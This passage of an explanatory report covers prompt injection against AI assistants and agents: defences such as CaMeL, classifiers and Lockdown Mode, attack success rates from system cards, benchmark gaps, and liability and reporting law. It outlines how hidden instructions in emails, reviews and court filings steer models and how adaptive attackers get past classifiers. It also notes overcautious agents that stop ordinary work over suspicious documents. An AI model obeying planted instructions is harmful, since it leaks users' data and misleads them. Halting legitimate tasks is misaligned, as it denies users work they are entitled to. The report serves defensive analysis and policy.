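IBM's study offers some support for this reply. The most common causes of AI-related incidents in the study were compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27 per cent each. Open-source and commercially supplied systems had similar incident rates, and IBM concludes that how organisations secure AI matters more than which kind they use. But similar rates would also be expected if every model had the same defect, so this finding does not rule out the models as a cause. Prompt injection was the second most expensive type of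 incident, at an average of $5.89 million, although the published accounts do not give the number of cases behind that average.

Both sides can be right, because a defect in the model and a gap in the deployer's policy can contribute to the same incident. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can plan for them, and requires operators to tell users. This is fair only if the operator can act on the warning. A shop can cap refunds, but Copilot's customers could not fix Microsoft's link filter. In EchoLeak, Microsoft had decided both how the model worked and where its answers could send data, so the gap was Microsoft's. The reply is also weak for false answers, because a hostile review can cause them even when the assistant has access to very little.

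## How well do the available safeguards close the gaps?

About half of the recurring gaps, such as weak identity checks, missing logs and unanswered reports, need ordinary administration, and no AI safeguard will close them. For the rest, suppliers and researchers offer four kinds of safeguard: training the model to rank instructions by source, screening text with classifiers, asking a person to approve risky actions, and designing the system so that untrusted content can influence very little. Most products combine several of these.

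### Training the model to rank its sources

Only the company that trains a model can teach it to rank instructions by their source. The company prepares examples in which a low-ranking source contradicts a high-ranking one, such as a web page with an instruction to abandon the user's question, and rewards the model for answering the question anyway. After many such examples, the model becomes less likely to obey an instruction in a tool result, but it may still do so because nothing enforces the ranking.

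Schneier and Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), object that an attacker can get around a ranking of instructions by claiming priority, and around markers that set off untrusted text by adding markers of their own. They are right that neither method creates a real boundary, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion supports them. But their objection doesn't show how often such tricks succeed, and training has made them succeed much less often.

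Training has worked better against some attack routes than others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when testers typed attacks into the chat, but higher rates when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content. These indirect injections are also the attacks in which the user is usually the victim.

Training can also make agents too cautious, so that some stop work whenever a document looks suspicious. This prevents theft but helps attackers who only want to disrupt the user's task.

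### Classifiers that screen text and actions

A classifier works alongside the model and estimates whether text is an attack. Anthropic runs classifiers called prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. A second classifier examines the model's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. The combination, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is now the default in Claude Code, its programming agent.

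Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. That is a little optimistic, because one well-disguised message could get past both. If an email looks like a normal request from a supplier, the first classifier may pass it, and the second may pass the resulting payment because it looks normal too.

Chang and colleagues describe other ways that safeguards can miss attacks. A small classifier may be unable to process a language that the larger model can. It may also check documents one at a time and miss an attack whose parts are harmless until the model combines them. Some defences run the agent on a substitute task to see whether a document diverts it, but an instruction triggered only by a particular request may do nothing during that check.

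False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless pages, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight pages that contained an injection. A deployer would soon turn down its sensitivity. Inboxes may contain more attacks than the public web, which would improve the ratio, but nobody has published a comparable count.

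### Asking a person

When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, users chose which websites Claude could access, and Claude asked permission before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. Willison (2025) said this approach showed the most awareness of the risks so far, but he still predicted it would fail because ordinary users cannot be expected to judge such risks.

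Approval works less well when the attacker has changed one detail of a requested action than when the action is plainly unrelated to the request. Chang and colleagues add that a reviewer can judge only what the screen shows. If the model received text that the page doesn't normally display, a careful person may approve the page without seeing the attack. Showing that text would help, but the reviewer might still not recognise it as hostile.

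Auto mode moves many of these decisions from the user to a classifier. This avoids tired users approving everything, but it replaces their judgement with another machine estimate.

### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

All three safeguards above try to recognise an attack. A design-level limit instead restricts what text can do, whether or not anyone recognises it as hostile. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

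Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest quotation and send it to the finance department. An ordinary assistant reads the inbox and then decides what to do next, so a hostile email can affect the decision. CaMeL divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, picks out the quotation and sends it to finance.
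2. A reading model extracts what the program needs from the emails, such as a price or a date. It cannot make tool calls.
3. The software runs the program. It labels every value with its origin and with who may see it, and checks those labels against the deployer's rules before each tool call.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it may fool the reading model, but that model cannot send anything. The planning model never receives the email, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox. A hostile email might still supply a false address where the program needs one. The labels help in such cases because a rule can use them to forbid sending an internal document to an address that came from an outsider's message.

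CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", uses labels that adapt Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. These labels can work with language models because CaMeL keeps the sources apart from the start, so ordinary software can track them.

This design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or send data where the rules forbid it, but only if the software is correct and the rules are good. It also doesn't ensure that the information the reading model extracts is true. If a malicious quotation makes that model report a false price, the program will still send that price to finance.

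With its security guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents. The same kind of system without the defence completed 84 per cent. The loss is modest, but it falls mainly on tasks that cannot be planned in advance. For example, an employee who asks the assistant to "deal with whatever Sam's email asks for" wants the email to determine the plan, which CaMeL is built to prevent.

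*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this difficulty is widespread. An agent can't work unless some outside text influences it, such as the documentation for a tool it uses. Rules are also hard to write when an agent works through a screen. A rule about sending money is easy to state, but the software may detect only a click at a certain position, with nothing to indicate that the click sends money.

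In 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL's design to computer-use agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen, including branches for the different things it might find. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. A hostile page could also mislead the agent into taking the wrong branch, so that it followed steps the planner had approved for different circumstances.

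Microsoft's related system, FIDES, also tracks where information came from and restricts where it can go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically, so the same rule gives the same result every time. That is true of attacks the rules cover, but hostile text from a trusted source or the assistant's own memory can still get past restrictions based on how a source is labeled.

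### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Most people cannot rebuild their assistant around two models, but they can switch features off. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes a security setting that OpenAI began offering in June 2026 to do this. Lockdown Mode disables live web browsing, agent mode, deep research (which compiles long reports from many sources), image retrieval, file downloads and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code. The June release covered logged-in users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and on Business plans that customers set up themselves.

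The setting restricts the outbound channel, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. ChatGPT can still read a hostile document while it has private information in its context, but it has far fewer ways to send that information out.

Lockdown Mode does not stop injection. Constantin notes that an uploaded PDF or a stored copy of a web page can still influence the model. An answer could therefore contain a false figure, or a false notice like the one in Permiso's demonstration. The setting also removes much of what people want from an agent, so it suits a lawyer with confidential papers better than someone planning a holiday. People who don't know about the risk are unlikely to turn it on.

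### What the system cards report

A system card is a supplier's description of a model's tests and known weaknesses. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat singled out Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 because, unlike other suppliers' cards, it reported injection results separately for each setting.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the figures below. Where the table shows two figures, the first is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards in the last column are the injection probes, except in the browser test, which used all of auto mode.

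| Setting | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (coding, tools, computer use) | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
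| Web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The same model's attack success rate therefore ranges from zero to 57 per cent, depending on the test. The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks submitted in public competitions. For the coding tests, it trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the tests. Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That is reasonable, but an attacker who wants to rob users of a popular product can buy the product and practise attacks on it.

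The coding figures also show one safeguard interfering with another. When a separate classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. Roughly nine in ten of the diverted requests must have ended in a successful attack. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, but the two groups are not strictly comparable because the classifier chose which requests to divert. A deployer who pays for the newer model may therefore not always get its resistance to attacks.

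On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best model outside Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most other rivals had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic's models were tested without injection-specific safeguards, while the public versions of the rival models may have had some, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Anthropic.

These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they are only a rough guide to those models. A newer version is not always safer. Fable 5.1 did worse than the earlier Opus 5 against the first coding attacker, largely because of the diverted requests, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its alignment section that an absence of observed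 failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and this also applies to injection tests.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

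Anthropic observes that an attacker can email one message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Each user faces a small risk, but the attacker has a good chance of succeeding against at least one of them. In November 2025, Anthropic said that the roughly 1 per cent success rate of attacks on its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk".

Repeated attack attempts are not fully independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 per cent with ten and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so extra attempts helped less than independence would predict.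 A hundred attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success more than thirteenfold.

An attacker can have a low success rate per attempt and still succeed in most scenarios. With the probes on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but it eventually succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A deployer reading a system card therefore needs to know how many attempts the testers allowed and whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios.

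### Weaknesses in the tests

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks for prompt injection. They used nine dimensions, each with two categories, and checked whether the benchmarks tested every combination of categories from two different dimensions. One combination is an instruction that comes from a trusted source and is meant to change the agent's memory. Together, the benchmarks left 13 per cent of the 144 combinations untested, or about 19.

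Most individual benchmarks, however, covered only a small part of the range, and suppliers often quote just one. The count also includes only pairs, whereas a real attack has a category in all nine dimensions at once. When the researchers altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill particular gaps, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed. A defence can therefore do well on thousands of cases because most of them test the same few things.

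Training has a similar problem. Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attack tool against it, collecting the attacks that work and training the agent on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers from three universities (KTH in Sweden, Waterloo in Canada and Zhejiang in China) tested whether a bigger collection makes a better defence. They ran two published tools against a small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282.

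The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They attributed this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds one successful trick tends to reword it thousands of times.

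The study compared two trained models with each other, not with an untrained one, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is harmful. The difference of eight tasks out of 40 could also be partly due to chance, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the original model was weak. Still, the number of attacks a supplier claims to have trained on is of little use without the number of different techniques among them.

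The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on as many as 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65 per cent against 62, so resistance to attacks need not make an agent less useful.

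Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published defences, so Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own browser test comes close to using such a set, because the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model. Even if the test's 110 scenarios were typical of real use and no attack succeeded in any of them, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3 per cent of scenarios.

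In August 2026, Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the Copilot memory attack, tried something closer to an adaptive attack. According to Willison, Rehberger reported that it worked about 80 per cent of the time against Claude Code's auto mode. The browser test used a different product, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they show that a zero success rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

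### Better models or tighter limits?

Some people expect better models to reduce the risk enough for ordinary use. In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". After Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

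Test results suggest that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's tests, attackers given ten attempts succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and 0.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The two tests used different attacks, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fiftyfold fall. When models were tested on injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real web pages, they followed them in only 1.6 per cent of runs.

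Others argue that only limits on access are sufficient. Schneier wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that the problem may never be fully solved. David C and Meta, with its Rule of Two, also rely more on limits than on the model.

Their best evidence now comes from Anthropic's own results. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained an attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts on the same model and the same scenarios. The earlier figure was therefore low as much because of the attacker's limits as because of the model's resistance. Opus 5's score after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general benchmark also rose, from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September,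 when the benchmark included newer attacks.

However, limits have worked less well in practice than in theory. Microsoft's and Salesforce's lists of approved sites both failed, and CaMeL's guarantee also depends on somebody writing the right rules. Still, the two companies could fix those faults once they knew about them, whereas nobody can be sure that retraining a model has removed a weakness rather than only the known ways of exploiting it.

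The disagreement is partly about how much damage one successful attack can do. If the shop's payment software caps refunds at £50 and an attacker fools the assistant once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts cost the shop about £50. A better model makes that loss rarer, and the shop can reasonably accept the remaining losses. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in an assistant that can reset the password of any account. For such actions, the evidence favours those who want limits.

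Limits on access do little to prevent false answers, such as a chatbot recommending a blue kettle because a review contains an injected instruction. Against that sort of attack, a deployer depends mostly on how well the supplier has trained the model and on whether a classifier flags the review.

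## Who is responsible, and what must be reported?

Four parties can share responsibility when an injected instruction causes harm: the person who planted it, the company that supplied the model, the deployer and the user. Few laws mention prompt injection, so courts and regulators mostly apply older rules on fraud, negligence, contracts and personal data. Separate laws cover who must report an incident, and under most of them the duty to report depends on what the attack exposed or damaged, not on how it worked.

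### What law and contract require of each party

The person who planted the instruction is usually the most to blame and the hardest to find. Stealing data or money through a chatbot is still theft or fraud, and computer crime law may also apply. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to perform a function in order to get unauthorised access to data. That would describe EchoLeak's email well if a criminal had sent it. The main US federal statute depends on whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. This test fits prompt injection less neatly, because anyone may fill in a company's enquiry form, and the company's own agent then opens the customer records.

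A model supplier's duties to a deployer come mainly from their contract. Standard terms usually cap the supplier's liability and make the deployer responsible for whatever it builds on the model. Two EU laws will add to these duties. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that manufacturers must judge risks against a regulatory threshold, not their own tolerance or budget. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This could affect AI assistants considerably, since no available measure fully prevents prompt injection, but the effect depends heavily on how much remaining risk regulators will accept.

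The other law is the EU AI Act, which is strictest on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or access to essential services. Under amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can also ask the original provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes. The provider must answer unless it has clearly ruled out such use.

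The deployer usually owes the most to the people harmed, because they dealt with the deployer and may never have heard of the supplier. Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a deployer that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller" of that data. It must keep the data secure to a level appropriate to the risk and choose suppliers that can do the same. A supplier that handles the data on the deployer's behalf has its own duty to secure it, so both can be at fault.

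An innocent user has few duties beyond following an employer's rules or a service's terms. The employee in EchoLeak would not have broken either by asking Copilot a question. In a direct injection, however, the user planted the instruction.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot did not involve prompt injection. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said that a customer could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

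In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

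Reasonable reliance separates Moffatt from most direct injections. The person who got the Chevrolet chatbot to agree to a $1 Tahoe knew that the dealership had not meant to offer one. A customer misled by an indirect injection is in a position much closer to Moffatt's. If a review containing malicious instructions made a shop's assistant promise a five-year guarantee, the customer would have relied on the shop's own website. The shop could reply that a stranger had tampered with the answer, so the dispute would be over whether the shop had been negligent. The weakness has been public since 2022, so a shop that fed unscreened reviews to its assistant would have some trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

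However, the decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it did not produce and giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A deployer with clear terms and evidence of testing might do better. The ruling also concerns only a chatbot's statements, so it gives little guidance on one that leaks a file or resets a stranger's password.

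### The Connecticut court filings

In August 2026, a court in Connecticut penalised Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical group without a lawyer, for hiding instructions to AI systems in his court filings. The two documents, filed on 24 July, contained text invisible to human readers. It instructed any AI system reading the documents to agree with Elliott's position and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as a mistake. Judge Walter Spader noticed something odd in the filings while reviewing the case on paper.

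This was an attempted indirect injection with no known effect. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text reached no system that could have influenced a ruling. The court also considered the other side's lawyers possible targets, since they might have used an AI tool to summarise the documents.

Spader ordered Elliott on 31 July to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid messages in further filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing whether the court's AI read his filings, and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe the auditing explanation.

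Connecticut already had a court rule requiring people to verify what an AI tool produces, but the decision quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) found that such a rule does not cover someone who manipulates the tool's input. Spader found no American decision on the same conduct, so he relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings and every litigant's duty of candour, and cited a Brazilian ruling in support. Elliott's case continues, but as a penalty he lost permission to file electronically and must bring his documents to the clerk's office on paper.

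A trial judge's unpublished order does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to reuse wherever someone owes a duty of honesty, as a job applicant or a company bidding for a contract might. Spader could punish the attempt itself, without proof of harm, because Elliott was already before the court and had signed the documents. The order is therefore less useful against strangers such as the owner of a hostile web page, who has usually made no promise to anybody.

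### Which incidents trigger a report

The table shows the main reporting duties. The dates for the AI Act are those set in July 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Organisation responsible for the data | Exposure of listed kinds of personal information | Varies by state | In force |
| GDPR (EU and UK) | Controller, often the deployer | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | In force |
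| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
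| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Data breach laws are the most likely to apply, and they are why Meta's explanation of the Instagram takeovers is public. Every US state has one, and they can apply even when there are few victims, as with the 30 people in Maine. But they typically protect a name combined with sensitive data, such as a Social Security number, bank details or, in many states, a password. If criminals had used ForcedLeak to copy a list of sales contacts, many states would not have required any notice.

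The GDPR is broader because it covers any information about an identifiable person, including a work email address. A breach can be accidental, and the recipient need not be malicious. When a support bot showed De Ceukelaire someone else's profile, that would have counted as a breach under EU law, although a company could argue that disclosure to a professional tester posed little risk. If that argument held, the company would have to record the breach internally but not notify the regulator. If the risk to people is high, the controller must notify both them and the regulator.

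If a criminal had exploited EchoLeak, each affected company would probably have been the controller, with Microsoft handling data on its behalf. Microsoft would have had to tell its customers without undue delay after learning of the breach, and the customers' 72 hours to report it would have started once they knew. A deployer that keeps poor logs may never learn of an attack, and so may never have to report it.

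No breach law covers a wrong answer that exposes no personal data. If a prompt injection makes a shop's assistant recommend a particular kettle, the shop has no breach to report, however many customers are misled.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act's reporting duties began on schedule (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Three days later, Markovic reported that the website for submitting reports was live (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). Before the duties began, companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mainly voluntarily, according to Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (*Get Ready*, 2026).

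A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or after a month for a severe incident. This timetable works for a faulty link filter but poorly for a model's general tendency to obey injected text, because a fix may never become available, in which case the final report would never be due.

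Many chatbots fall outside the Act, which covers products that a user downloads, installs or otherwise receives. The Commission's guidance, which is not legally binding, generally excludes software that people only use remotely, so a chat window on a shop's website is probably not covered. The Act probably does cover an assistant's phone app, since DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission's answers to common questions treat apps from an app store as covered. The servers behind the app can count too, if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the app could not perform one of its functions without them. Copilot could therefore be covered in an installed copy of Word but not in a browser, which is odd when the flaw is on Microsoft's servers.

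Hosted services outside the Act may come under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law that covers certain digital service providers, or DORA, which covers finance. A small shop with a chatbot will often be subject to neither.

The trigger for reporting is also narrow. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, limits reportable vulnerabilities to those known to be exploited by a malicious actor, so EchoLeak and the other demonstrations would not have qualified. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, not to the public. Addleshaw Goddard adds that manufacturers must inform affected users according to the risk, but are not required to make a public disclosure. The new duty may therefore give authorities more information without changing the public counts.

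### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's cybersecurity rule, Article 15, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That describes prompt injection well, although the article's list of AI-specific attacks does not name it. The rule was due to apply in August 2026, but the July amendments moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys or medical devices. Systems in the first group that are on the market by the new date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

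Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Law firms' guides from 2025 give August 2026 as the start date, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now gives the same two later dates. Reports go to national authorities, or to the EU's AI Office if the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must promptly tell the provider (DLA Piper, 2025). A shop that builds an assistant on a rented model and offers it under its own name may itself be the "provider" under the Act.

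The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems would not cover most of the chatbots in the public cases, because answering questions about parcels or cars is not a high-risk use. Screening CVs with a language model is, but a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If a candidate lost an interview because a rival's CV contained an instruction to the model, only the last category could apply, and it's unclear whether it would without some kind of discrimination. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

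### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced "frontier" models, covers only far more serious events. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which MultiState (2025) summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

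A prompt injection could meet that standard in theory. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), counts acts by a model that would be theft or extortion if a human committed them, so an injected instruction that led agents to steal more than $1 billion without human oversight might qualify. The Instagram breach falls far short of that standard. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This exclusion closely resembles Meta's defence that the fault lay in a separate code path.

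New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, but legislators amended it to follow that law closely, and it requires reports of the same kind of extreme event. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, so neither requires an ordinary deployer to report anything.

### When a flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE is a public identifier for a specific vulnerability, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. Large suppliers usually issue the numbers for their own products. The system developed around software that customers install, because they used the number to identify what to patch. Customers don't need to do anything when a supplier fixes a flaw on its own servers, and for years such flaws seldom got a number.

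That has partly changed. Since 2024, the CVE programme has told issuers in its rules not to refuse a CVE number merely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. The rules recommend issuing one when a flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the supplier needs to act, but the supplier generally decides whether a flaw meets those criteria. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install, and EchoLeak received one under that policy. Salesforce does not appear to have issued one for ForcedLeak, which had a slightly higher severity score than EchoLeak.

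A CVE describes a flaw in a product, so it leaves out mistakes in one company's own set-up, such as whatever DPD's update changed or the missing address check at Instagram. The underlying weakness of language models has no CVE number either, because it belongs to no single product. CVEs also don't record attacks on individual victims, so a customer can learn from EchoLeak's entry that the flaw existed, but not whether anyone used it on the customer's data before the fix.

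Voluntary databases fill some of these gaps when an event reaches the news. The OECD's monitor has an entry for Elliott's filings (*Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court*, 2026), even though they affected no AI system. If a supplier hid the same kind of instruction in a confidential quotation and the buyer's AI assistant followed it, there would probably be no public record.

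### Should there be a specific duty to report?

The argument for a specific reporting duty is mainly that this evidence is missing. Nobody outside the companies knows how often attacks arrive through email or shared documents. Reports required by existing laws won't fill this gap, because those laws don't cover false answers, harm without personal data, or most attacks on ordinary deployers. Many deployers also rent the same few models, so a technique that works on one company's assistant may work on another's. An early report could let a supplier or a national response team warn the other companies. Ezell and colleagues want regulators to be able to demand the logs that public databases lack, which would help explain incidents as well as count them.

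Opponents can point out that companies already have to file many reports. Orrick notes that reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with reporting under the GDPR and NIS2, and one attack on a large supplier could require all three. A duty to report attempts would also be nearly useless, because there are so many of them. Fullpath counted more than 3,000 in one weekend. Deployers with the best logs would file the most reports and look the least safe, which might discourage others from keeping logs. Detailed reports could also help attackers if they leaked before a fix.

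A duty to report prompt injections would be hard to enforce because the term is hard to define. Specialists still disagree about whether the Instagram takeovers qualify, and a well-advised company would use the narrower definition to avoid reporting. A duty based on the outcome would be easier to enforce. For example, the law could require a deployer to report any case above some threshold of harm in which its chatbot disclosed data, moved money or changed an account without authority. The deployer would then state the cause, including any untrusted content involved.

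Part of this would need only a better reporting form. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's entry for the Instagram breach gives the description as "Other" and leaves the type of information acquired blank. A question about whether an AI system carried out the unauthorised action would take a company little effort to answer, and would let researchers find such cases without relying on news coverage. It would still miss every incident below the reporting threshold, including most false answers. Researchers would probably learn more about those from a sample of deployers' logs than from another legal duty.
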